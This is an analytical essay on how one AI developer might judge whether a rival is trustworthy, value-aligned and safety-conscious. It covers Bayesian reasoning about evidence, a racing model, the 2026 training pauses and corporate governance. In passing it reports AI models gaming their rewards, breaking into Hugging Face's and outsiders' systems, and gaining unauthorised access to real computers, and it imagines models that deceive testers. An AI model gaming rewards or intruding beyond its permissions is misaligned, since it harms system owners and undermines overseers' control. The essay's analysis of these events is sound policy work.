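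The bar also depends on whose gains and losses count. For the public, *G* is the benefit of a safer route to AGI. OpenAI's shareholders, however, could lose most of their investment if the company gave way to even a perfectly trustworthy rival. Their *G* may be negative, in which case no evidence about the rival would make assistance worthwhile to them.

### How much a piece of evidence is worth

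Trust is calibrated when it is as strong as the evidence justifies. If a judge gives each of many developers an 80 per cent chance of keeping its word, about 80 per cent of them should go on to keep it. A judge who trusts too easily will help companies that misuse the help, and one who trusts too little will keep racing against companies that would have cooperated.

Calibrating trust requires evidence that outsiders can examine. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) compares AI companies with aircraft manufacturers. It argues that passengers trust a manufacturer because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that keep flying safe, not because of the company's publicity about safety. It calls on AI developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. "We take safety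 seriously" is too vague to qualify, but "We test every new model for hacking skills before our staff can use it" would qualify if someone could inspect the records.

They conceded that not every important claim can be verified. A company might also face the decision in the assist clause only once, and nobody can check a judge's calibration on a single case. People could check it on smaller predictions, such as whether a rival will publish a promised report on time.

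Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move a judge. Suppose the judge starts at 0.5, and the rival publishes a safety policy. If 90 per cent of trustworthy developers would publish one, and so would 60 per cent of untrustworthy developers, the new probability is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60.

Suppose the rival instead does something expensive, which 60 per cent of trustworthy developers would do but only 10 per cent of untrustworthy ones. The probability that it is trustworthy rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or about 0.86, which meets a threshold of 0.8 but not one of 0.95. If the judge had both pieces of evidence and they were independent, the probability would still be only 0.90.

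The judge would learn more from a missing policy than from a published one. Only 10 per cent of trustworthy developers would fail to publish a policy, against 40 per cent of untrustworthy developers, so its absence should lower the judge's probability that the developer is trustworthy from 0.5 to 0.20. Judges therefore have a reason to keep asking for published policies, even though the policies do little to show which of the companies that have them are trustworthy.

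A costly signal is an act that an untrustworthy developer wouldn't imitate, because it couldn't afford to or would gain too little from it. A large expense isn't enough by itself. If trustworthy and untrustworthy developers would both willingly spend a billion dollars on a safety laboratory, perhaps because it helps them recruit, then the laboratory is no evidence of trustworthiness.

### What the pauses of 2026 cost

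In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave up training time or delayed products for safety. These are the best available cases for testing whether a pause is a costly signal.

After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It disclosed the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and by 1 September it considered its new model Astra safe enough to release.

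OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not publish a total. It did estimate that its expanded monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent of the computing power used to run the models being monitored. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported an outside estimate of $4 million to $15 million for the computing power used to investigate the break-in, which doesn't measure what the pause cost.

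The pause is some evidence that OpenAI keeps its promises. Forlini reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had committed it to pause development if a model reached the "Critical" level of risk, and that OpenAI had concluded Astra might have reached that level. But OpenAI was also under pressure to act, because it was preparing to go public and several of its senior safety staff had left. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom called the pause a legitimate effort, and argued that more researchers would have left without it. OpenAI might therefore have paused even if it cared only about keeping its staff.

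Outsiders could confirm little of this. OpenAI's announcement did not include records showing which training runs had stopped, and the company had not yet published a full technical account of the break-in. Forlini noted that without one, it was hard to tell whether the new safeguards were adequate. The length of a pause is weak evidence of adequacy. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that the point was for companies to give themselves "enough time" to reach a reasonable standard of safety, whatever that took. OpenAI said it restarted the large run once its new requirements were in place, a judgment it made itself.

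Anthropic's summer pause was even harder to detect. According to Axios, the company said in mid-August that it would not need to pause its most capable models, given the safeguards described in its risk report. On 31 August it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused, for several weeks, the training of unreleased models in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the sets of tasks and tools with which a model trains). Most of this training had already resumed.

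Anthropic said it had made these changes over the previous month, so the pause was probably under way when it said that it did not need one. Both statements can be true, since a company can stop using some environments without halting work on a model. But a competitor that relied on Anthropic's statement that it did not need a pause would have misjudged what the company was doing. The disclosure did not fully clear this up. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported in September that the company had paused "training of unreleased models", which is broader than what Anthropic had described.

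Anthropic gave no figure for the cost of the pause, but it described earlier sacrifices. In February it discarded three days of training after a model began to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and that spring it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Several sacrifices over months are more persuasive than one made under public scrutiny, but all these accounts come from Anthropic. The company planned an independent review by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, of the incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, but it did not announce a review of the pause.

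On 30 November, Amodei disclosed three separate measures. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the automated filters for dangerous requests. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its controls. Finally, it had postponed the pretraining of its next model, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Some coverage merged these measures. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) applied the six weeks to the model's release.

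CyberScoop quoted Amodei as calling the delays to release and internal use "costly", but he did not say how much revenue they had cost. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Critics who tried to measure the effect found it much smaller. Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since Anthropic's other research would continue. He thought this was a slight underestimate.

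Lifland's figure measures how much extra time the delay gives the world, which can be small even when the delay is expensive for the company. He expected another of Anthropic's measures to gain more time. This is an experimental rule that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. He estimated that if Anthropic kept to the rule throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

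Investors didn't seem to mind the November delays. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). One morning's trading does not show that the delays cost Anthropic nothing, and the company could not have been sure investors would react this way when it decided on them. But if investors come to reward companies for announcing pauses, untrustworthy companies will announce them too. Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. That may be a better signal, because it is disruptive and many people inside the company would notice if it were a sham.

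### Safety by press release

A sceptic could dismiss all of these announcements as publicity, because the company decides what to disclose and when, describes its own sacrifice, and gets the credit before anyone can check. A commenter on the LessWrong post StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, raised this worry, suggesting that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that somebody would blow the whistle on a fake pause. The risk of exposure is a real deterrent, but it depends on an employee who knows enough to recognise the deception and is willing to risk their career to reveal it.

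*Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, accuses AI companies of changing their message to suit the audience. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulating AI was important, but by 2025 the company was warning that regulation would weaken America's lead over China. This is a good reason to discount what companies say about safety, but a weaker reason to discount a pause, because a company that really stops a training run loses time no matter who the audience is.

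The value of a pause as evidence therefore depends heavily on whether outsiders can verify it. Suppose the costly act in the earlier example, which 60 per cent of trustworthy developers and 10 per cent of untrustworthy ones would perform, is a pause. Suppose also that another 40 per cent of untrustworthy developers would announce a pause without stopping anything important. A judge who can verify the pause should still raise the probability that the developer is trustworthy from 0.5 to 0.86. A judge who sees only the announcement should raise it to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.25), or about 0.55, which is a smaller increase than the one from the published policy.

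On this evidence, the pauses of 2026 should raise a competitor's trust in both companies somewhat, but not enough to justify a step as drastic as assistance. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. Anthropic also wrote that pacing across the field should be "legible and verifiable", but it hadn't applied this standard to its own summer pause, which it treated as an internal decision. By November, outside evaluators were working inside the company and might be able to confirm the later delays.

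A verified pause in 2026 would still leave some doubt about how a developer would behave in the last months of the race, because its reputation may no longer matter then. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought Amodei would not fake a pause now, because he would lose trust for very little gain, but might do so if superintelligence were only a few months away.

### When knowing more makes a race worse

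Better information has helped the judge in every case discussed so far, but some kinds of information can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows this with a mathematical model.

In their model, each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team is just as happy for its rival to win safely, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory no better than a disaster.

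Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the laggard can win only by going below *s* − *d*, so winning is worth almost *s* − *d* to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the level of enmity between the teams. The laggard will cut its precautions and overtake if *s* − *d* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently if *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. To avoid being overtaken, the leader must keep its safety level at or below *d*/*e*. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

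Suppose neither team knows either team's capability, only that each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. With full enmity, both choose a safety level of 0.5. Cutting safety from 0.50 to 0.49 would raise a team's chance of winning by about 2 per cent, from 0.50 to about 0.51, but would also make a victory 2 per cent less likely to be safe, so the team would gain nothing. The chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both teams learned both capabilities, the leader would choose a safety level equal to its lead. The average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster would rise to about 67 per cent.

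In the model, knowing a rival's progress is harmful because it reveals when a race is close. A team that can't see its rival only modestly improves its chance of winning with each precaution it skips, but a leader that sees a rival just behind it knows that almost any precaution could make it lose. If Amodei is right that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, they are in the kind of race where the model predicts the most danger.

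This result is about knowledge of capabilities. It gives developers no reason to keep their safety practices secret, because no developer in the model can prove to a rival that it is being careful. Evidence of care can help when a developer would rather match a careful rival than overtake it, as in the example with payoffs of 4 and 3. The same evidence could do harm if the developer would rather overtake, because it would show the developer that a small shortcut might be enough to win.

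In practice, it is hard for a developer to show competitors how careful it is being without also showing how far it has got. To explain why Astra needed stronger safeguards, OpenAI disclosed that the model had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. Competitors learned about both OpenAI's caution and its progress. Anthropic would also need to know both to apply the matching scenario in Appendix A. An outsider who saw everything but reported only on the safeguards could reassure competitors without revealing the developer's progress.

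Knowing a rival's aims could help even in this model, because it can reduce enmity. If the lead stays at 0.2 and the teams learn enough about each other's intentions to lower enmity from 1 to 0.4, the leader can raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.5. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can take every precaution, because the laggard would no longer gain by sacrificing safety to overtake it.

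## What "value-aligned" can mean when said of a company

The racing model treats a team's aims as a single number, but a company's aims are harder to pin down. Its founders, investors, engineers and customers may all want different things. When OpenAI promised to help a "value-aligned" project, it left a judge at least four ways to read the phrase:

- The company's leaders want what the judge wants.
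- The company serves humanity's interests, by a standard that doesn't depend on who is judging.
- Its legal form and its owners hold it to its stated mission.
- Its models are aligned.

"Value-aligned" is most useful when it means that a company has aims the judge can accept and a structure that keeps it pursuing them. A judge who plans to rely on the company for years needs both, and a well-behaved model doesn't establish that the company has either.

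### How the readings come apart

Each reading can be true of a company when the other three are false. For example, a government and the head of a local developer might both want their country to dominate AI. Their shared aim would leave foreigners worse off, investors could replace the developer's head next month, and the developer's models might still deceive their testers.

Another laboratory might give away an AI system that designs vaccines, even though the person judging the laboratory thinks such systems should stay secret. The laboratory does a great deal of good, but its only owner could sell it to anyone at any time, and its model sometimes invents results that the staff have to catch.

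A company can be legally bound to a bad mission. For example, a charter that nobody can amend could commit it to arming one side in a war, and the legal form would still be working as intended. An aligned model is even weaker evidence that a company has good aims, since a blackmailer's model is aligned if it does what the blackmailer wants.

Developers usually describe their aims in terms of humanity's interests. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and Anthropic's legal purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". It is hard to think of a decision that one permits and the other forbids. To apply either, a judge has to decide, for instance, how much risk of catastrophe to accept for earlier medical cures. Fair-minded judges could disagree about that,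 so the result of applying this neutral standard depends partly on the judge's own values. The standard still rules out some conduct, such as helping a customer start a plague, but it can't be used to rank companies that avoid such conduct.

A company's stated mission can also change. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares the company's tax filings. In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI's mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing released in November 2025 dropped the word "safely" and the phrase about financial return. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, argued that omitting safety would make it hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for it. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, thought the change made little difference because state attorneys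 general still require OpenAI's foundation to attend to safety. If Fried is right, anyone judging a company should spend less time on the wording of its mission and more on who can enforce that mission.

### Four hard cases

A developer can be extremely careful and still intend to concentrate power in a few hands. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's behaviour that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, spend its lead on alignment research, and then gamble on a "pivotal act", usually meaning one drastic use of AI to end the danger from everyone else's. Amodei denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The case is a useful test even if it is hypothetical, because a company with this plan could take every precaution and train perfectly aligned models. CA23 rejects the plan but concedes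 that people today are not very moral, so a well-meaning company might have reason to gather power. A judge who accepted that argument would approve of the company, but one who applied the principles in OpenAI's Charter should refuse, because they oppose undue concentrations of power and everyone else would have to hope that the company's good intentions lasted.

Suppose a laboratory's leaders mean well, its charter binds them and its models behave, but its security is weak. Somebody steals a copy of its best model, trains away the safeguards and uses it to attack hospitals. Whether the laboratory still counts as value-aligned depends on whether serving humanity is a matter of intentions or of results. It makes more sense to count the weak security against its safety-consciousness, which the assist clause also requires, because weak security and bad aims need different remedies. A company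 could start helping this laboratory by lending it security engineers, but lending them to a laboratory with bad aims would only make it more effective at pursuing those aims.

Whether a state-backed laboratory in a rival country counts as value-aligned depends heavily on the judge's own country. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". An American judge who agrees would refuse to assist such a laboratory in China even if its models were aligned and the state held it firmly to its mission, because state control is part of the objection. A Chinese judge could reason the same way about an American developer, especially after the Trump administration penalised Anthropic for limiting military use of its models. Both judges could be consistent, and they might still cooperate on something narrower than assistance, such as preventing the theft of models, without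 approving of each other's aims. This disagreement is becoming a practical problem because Chinese developers are catching up. Anthropic itself said in October that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched its Mythos models at exploiting software flaws, as Constantin (2026) notes in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*.

The remaining case is a company with a sound mission whose investors can replace its board. Anthropic's original structure came close to this. It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to balance profit against a public purpose. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this form permits directors to serve the public but doesn't make them accountable to it. The company therefore gave an independent trust the power to elect most of the board. But the trust's designers also allowed a large enough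 supermajority of stockholders to change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, a provision they called "a kind of failsafe" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The required supermajority would grow over time.

According to Gioino (2026) in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter consider it a strength that investors can dismiss the trustees. They draw a comparison with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose owner, Unilever, had agreed to independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to stop sales through the brand's Israeli licensee. Unilever lost billions in market value, overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights, so the directors' decision brought about what they had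 tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business. Fried expects trustees whom investors can dismiss to push less hard and survive longer.

That is a good argument for everyday decisions but a weaker one for cooperative commitments. Investors are most likely to use a failsafe when the mission becomes very expensive, and few things would cost them more than giving up a lead to help or wait for a competitor. An outsider also couldn't check how the failsafe worked. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found no such override in the company's certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

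Before selling shares to the public that autumn, Anthropic gave its seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the trust kept its power to elect most directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Outside investors are now much less likely to divert the company from its mission, but only because a very small group has more control over it. This brings Anthropic closer to the case of the careful developer with too much power.

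### Signs of good aims

Nobody can inspect a company's aims directly, so judges look for signs of them. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) calls these signs beneficence signals, defined as any way developers can express that their technology and methods are good for society. They include ethical principles, press releases, and anything else a company visibly does or fails to do.

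Published principles can fail to distinguish good developers from bad ones even if nobody is lying. The employees who wrote the principles may sincerely report what they intend, while the company's incentives lead it to act differently.

Rosenstock compares two signals in nature. A Thomson's gazelle leaps high in the air when it sees a predator, which an animal that wasn't agile would struggle to do. A poisonous frog advertises its poison with bright colours, which harmless frogs can copy. The leap works better because it requires the agility it advertises.

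The closest equivalent to the leap is a sign that consists of the conduct itself, such as Anthropic's filters for dangerous biology. By Amodei's account, they are so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals use them as a selling point against the company. Anthropic could hardly get that reputation without blocking the requests. A page describing its commitment to biosecurity would be closer to the frog's colours, because the company could publish the page and leave the filters off. But the filters are evidence about only one risk, and they don't show what Anthropic would do with a decisive lead.

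Vague language makes signals easier to fake. A merchant who sells two kilograms of rice as five will soon be caught, but one who sells by the "bushel" can shrink the bushel a little each year. Similarly, a developer can use "responsible" to mean slightly less caution each year without any single change looking like a broken promise.

Signals also become less reliable when people reward them. Rosenstock cites Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and the story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras until people began to breed them. A company can be rewarded for publishing a policy it doesn't follow, but when the signal is the conduct itself, the company has to act that way to get the reward, even if its motives are poor.

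For trust in general, Rosenstock favours the philosopher Karen Jones's definition, under which a trustworthy party is competent and treats others' reliance on it as a compelling reason to act as they expect. A judge could therefore look for occasions when a company did something inconvenient because others were relying on it. By that standard, Anthropic's February rewrite of its policy looks worse than it would if judged only against the old text, because the company had let people believe that it would pause regardless of what its rivals did.

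### Calvin and Amodei read the same record

In October 2026 two well-informed people publicly disagreed about what Anthropic's conduct showed. On 16 October, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft read like business interests had won out over safety, and that it arguably made dangerous models legally harder to block. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the demanding standard for blocking a model as a way to prevent abuse of that power. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Cimino also promised to revise the draft's limits on state law.

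Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of Encode AI, was not satisfied. On 19 October he wrote that Anthropic was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. He had nine complaints about the company, and Amodei replied to them on 21 October. Mowshowitz (2026) sets out both sides in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei's answers fall into three groups:

- He called four of the items ordinary business that predated the call to pace the frontier. Anthropic had started an in-house chip team, made deals for $500 billion of computing power, let its model Claude lead 26 per cent of AI development tasks, and spent heavily on speeding up its own AI research.
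- He defended two as necessary for flexibility. These were the February rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding rules for models used inside the company.
- He agreed that Anthropic could have handled three better. It had told Congress that a misconfiguration best explained incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders, a letter it later walked back. It had commented that "you can't do safety from second place". And it had circulated the draft bill.

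Amodei countered with nine decisions from the past year that he said had helped safety at a commercial cost. Anthropic had backed SB 53, California's AI safety law, and argued for a stronger version. It had imposed the biology filters and kept Mythos out of general release from February until June, while cyber-defence partners used it. It had refused the Pentagon's terms, supported limits on chip exports and turned away companies controlled from China. Amodei also listed a policy essay, Anthropic's long reports on its models and their risks, and a contribution of 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund.

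He acknowledged that a critic could find an ulterior motive for every item. Mowshowitz doesn't think any of them was a scheme and accepts that they were expensive, but believes other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to act in several cases. That makes them weaker evidence of the company's aims, because a company that had to delay a model for other reasons would have delayed it whatever its values were.

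The two lists also concern different kinds of sacrifice. Amodei's shows that Anthropic will give up revenue, customers and political favour. Calvin's complaints are mostly about speed and freedom of action, and the Mythos delay is the only item on Amodei's list in which Anthropic clearly gave up either. Amodei said Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" through that delay. Less than six weeks after the exchange, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, a sacrifice of the kind Calvin's list suggested it avoided. In the same announcement, Amodei argued that federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas, which was closer to his critics' position than the leaked draft had been.

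Anthropic filed its share prospectus five days after Amodei had listed the company's sacrifices to a critic. In Mowshowitz's reading, the prospectus played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. A prospectus has a different purpose from a reply to a critic, but it is useful evidence because a company can be sued for misleading investors. Anyone judging a developer should compare what it tells people who want caution with what it tells people who want returns.

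### The Race to the Top

Calvin and Amodei disagree most deeply about whether a company that wants AI to go well should try to lead. Amodei argues that it should, based on his theory of the Race to the Top, which holds that one careful company can make the others more careful. It can publish safety techniques for them to adopt, use responsible practices to attract talented people until competitors match those practices, and give the public detailed accounts of the risks. He believes a company can do all this much more effectively if it is leading. He therefore sees the chips, computing deals and automated research on Calvin's list as part of the method, but if his theory is wrong, they make the danger worse.

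The evidence for the theory is suggestive. CA23 opposes Anthropic's strategy but thinks the company has probably improved some of its competitors' practices. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that similar safety frameworks at rival laboratories don't prove Anthropic caused them, since the companies faced the same regulatory pressure. Amodei relies heavily on what new recruits tell the companies they turn down. But Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a practice to show that they fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies an exaggerated idea of how much the practice mattered.

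His main objection is still that Anthropic's example also speeds up the race to superintelligence. Amodei concedes much of this, writing that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He also writes that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. So the benefit of leading is only the *extra* influence a company has in first place compared with second, and this has to outweigh the extra speed its lead causes.

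Neither side has measured those quantities, but the embedded evaluators of September 2026 offer a small test. Anthropic committed to let outside assessors work inside the company during a quarter when, according to Mowshowitz, its models had fallen behind in practical quality. The White House soon called for similar steps across the industry. This is one case, and the government may have had its own reasons, but it suggests that a good practice can spread even when the company adopting it has no clear technical lead.

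Even if the theory is correct, it makes developers' values harder to judge. In the earlier example, a verified pause raised a judge's confidence in a developer from 50 to 86 per cent. Suppose another practice starts out as equally strong evidence, but recruits then start to favour developers that adopt it, and adoption rises to 90 per cent among well-meaning developers and 75 per cent among the rest. Seeing the practice would now raise the judge's confidence only from 50 to 55 per cent. The public may be much safer because so many developers have adopted the practice, but it is now very weak evidence of a developer's values.

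### Should a judge drop the values test?

Since good practices can come from poor motives, a judge might ignore motives and look only at conduct. Rosenstock's paper supports this. She writes that intentions "are not the sorts of things that can be detected" and warns against relying on them too much, even when predicting individual people. Conduct is also easier to check and leaves less room for the judge's politics. Calvin and Amodei could agree that Anthropic withheld Mythos for four months even if they disagreed about what sort of company it is.

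A less drastic option is to measure a company against the beliefs its leaders profess. So8res (2026) does this in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, arguing that anyone who builds superintelligence because they think they can't stop the race has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that force them to race. This test has the advantage of not requiring a neutral standard. But it rewards low ambitions, since a company that openly cared only about profit would pass easily.

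If a developer promises only to match a rival's safeguards, it can judge the rival by conduct alone, because good safeguards protect people whatever the rival's reasons for having them. Conduct alone is not enough if the developer promises to assist the rival. Rosenstock distrusts talk of intentions because they are visible only as behaviour in a particular context. But past behaviour also comes from a particular context. Every developer has so far had to worry about competitors, customers and regulators, and a company with decisive power might not have to. In a model that Rosenstock built with Cailin O'Connor, players who betray a partner can apologise, and cooperation can survive if apologies are costly or hard to fake. That result depends on the same players meeting repeatedly, so it gives little reassurance about a company that already has decisive power.

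Suppose a judge is 90 per cent sure that a developer behaves well under today's pressures, and thinks 70 per cent of developers that do so would still behave well with decisive power. If we ignore developers that behave badly now but would reform after winning, the chance that this one can be trusted with such power is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent. Being certain that it behaves well now would raise the figure only to 70 per cent, far below the 95 per cent required for assistance in the earlier example.

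The judge therefore still needs some form of the values test, but can apply it to the company's structure instead of its leaders' values. The judge would ask who could still stop the company after it had won, and whether the company could remove them. If an outside body with a secure veto raised the 70 per cent to 95, the overall chance would rise to about 86 per cent. If Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule its trust, it is only partly such a body.

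## What "safety-conscious" can mean, and how it is scored

A company whose acceptable aims an outside body can enforce could still cause a disaster through haste or incompetence. The assist clause covers this by also requiring the rival to be "safety-conscious". A developer is safety-conscious if it is disposed to give up speed or profit to reduce serious risk, and competent to reduce that risk. Without the competence, a developer ready to halt training at the first sign of danger might fail to notice the sign. A competent developer that lacks the disposition could find a dangerous fault and release the model anyway to beat a competitor.

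A developer needs both the right disposition and competence, so strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in the other. If a judge is 90 per cent sure of a developer's disposition and 50 per cent sure of its competence, and the two are independent, the chance that it has both is 45 per cent. Public raters mostly publish averages, which in this case would give 70 per cent.

### Records, policies and the law

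A developer can have a clean record because it is careful, because it is lucky, or because nobody noticed its accidents. Suppose a careful developer has a 5 per cent chance of a serious accident each year, and a careless one 20 per cent. The careful one then has an 86 per cent chance of three years without an accident (0.95³), and the careless one 51 per cent (0.8³). A judge who started at even odds should be only 63 per cent sure that a developer with three clean years is careful. The record is even weaker evidence about the next model, which may be able to do things no earlier model could.

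A written policy shows what a company has promised, which may differ from what it does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that xAI had committed to share its models' test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally reports them. A company with good safety practices may also write little down, and a judge who reads only policies will underrate it.

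Obeying the law is a weak test so far, partly because the law holds companies to standards they write themselves. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, so a developer that promises little has little to violate. The law can also miss the most dangerous models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the attack, a prototype OpenAI never meant to release. In China, where binding rules matter more than voluntary promises, a developer can comply with every rule and still have no safety plan of its own. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine developers, the expert panel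 described leaving extreme risks entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

These tests leave out what nuclear regulators call safety culture, roughly the shared habits that lead managers and workers to put safety ahead of competing goals. Regulators began to examine it after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. In a plant with a good safety culture, workers report their own mistakes, managers back anyone who stops a job, and operators investigate odd readings instead of explaining them away. American regulators station inspectors at each plant, who can see whether people behave this way. Stelling and colleagues adapted their criteria from nuclear power and other dangerous industries, but applied them only to documents. The Future of Life Institute admits that its focus on practices it can document may undervalue safety culture.

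### Eight kinds of evidence

Raters use dozens of criteria, most of which fall under eight headings. Published risk thresholds are the easiest to find. A developer that publishes them commits to stronger safeguards once a model can do something specific, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that developers define their thresholds differently, test at different intervals and leave different safety margins. A developer can look cautious by setting a threshold that no model will soon reach, or it can remove a threshold once a model reaches it. xAI's draft framework contained specific limits, which Grok 4 exceeded on tests of hacking ability in July 2025. Stelling and colleagues observe that the final framework, published in August, no longer had them.

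Evidence that safeguards work usually consists of test results in a model's documentation. The simplest way to fake it is to test lightly, because a model will look harmless if nobody tries hard to draw out its dangerous abilities. The Future of Life Institute therefore also assesses how hard developers tried. Its panel complained that no company had tested the flagship models it examined in a human uplift trial, which is a controlled experiment on whether AI makes people better at causing harm.

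Outsiders know least about the security of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Developers have a good reason to say little about their security, since details would help thieves, but a company with no security could give the same reason. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for public evidence of the protections that 16 companies had promised and found none for 11 of them.

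Incident disclosure has a similar problem, because a developer that hides its incidents looks the same as one that has had none. A developer can also appear candid by admitting only what the victim of an incident has already published.

The share of resources a company spends on safety would be good evidence of its disposition, but few companies publish it, and they can inflate the figure by counting ordinary product work as safety. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of its computing power to a new team for aligning very advanced AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders left, The Next Web reports. The Future of Life Institute has no indicator for this share and looks instead at published safety research and support for outside researchers.

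Outsiders can check a published whistleblowing policy for anonymous channels and a ban on retaliation, but of the nine developers in the institute's comparison, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published one. Outsiders find it much harder to see what happens to people who use those channels. The panel thought Meta's policy was of reasonable quality but undermined by the company's enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that bars someone from criticising the company.

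The value of an outside review depends on how independent the reviewer is from the developer. A developer can choose a friendly reviewer, pay for the work, restrict what the reviewer sees, veto what the reviewer publishes, or bring the reviewer in late. OpenAI told the institute that its external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", so the outside testers could not have warned about that period.

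The remaining test is whether a company keeps its promises, which anyone with a good archive can check without access to the company. A company can pass easily by promising only what it "may consider", or by rewriting a promise before it becomes hard to keep. By July 2026 the institute's reviewers had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

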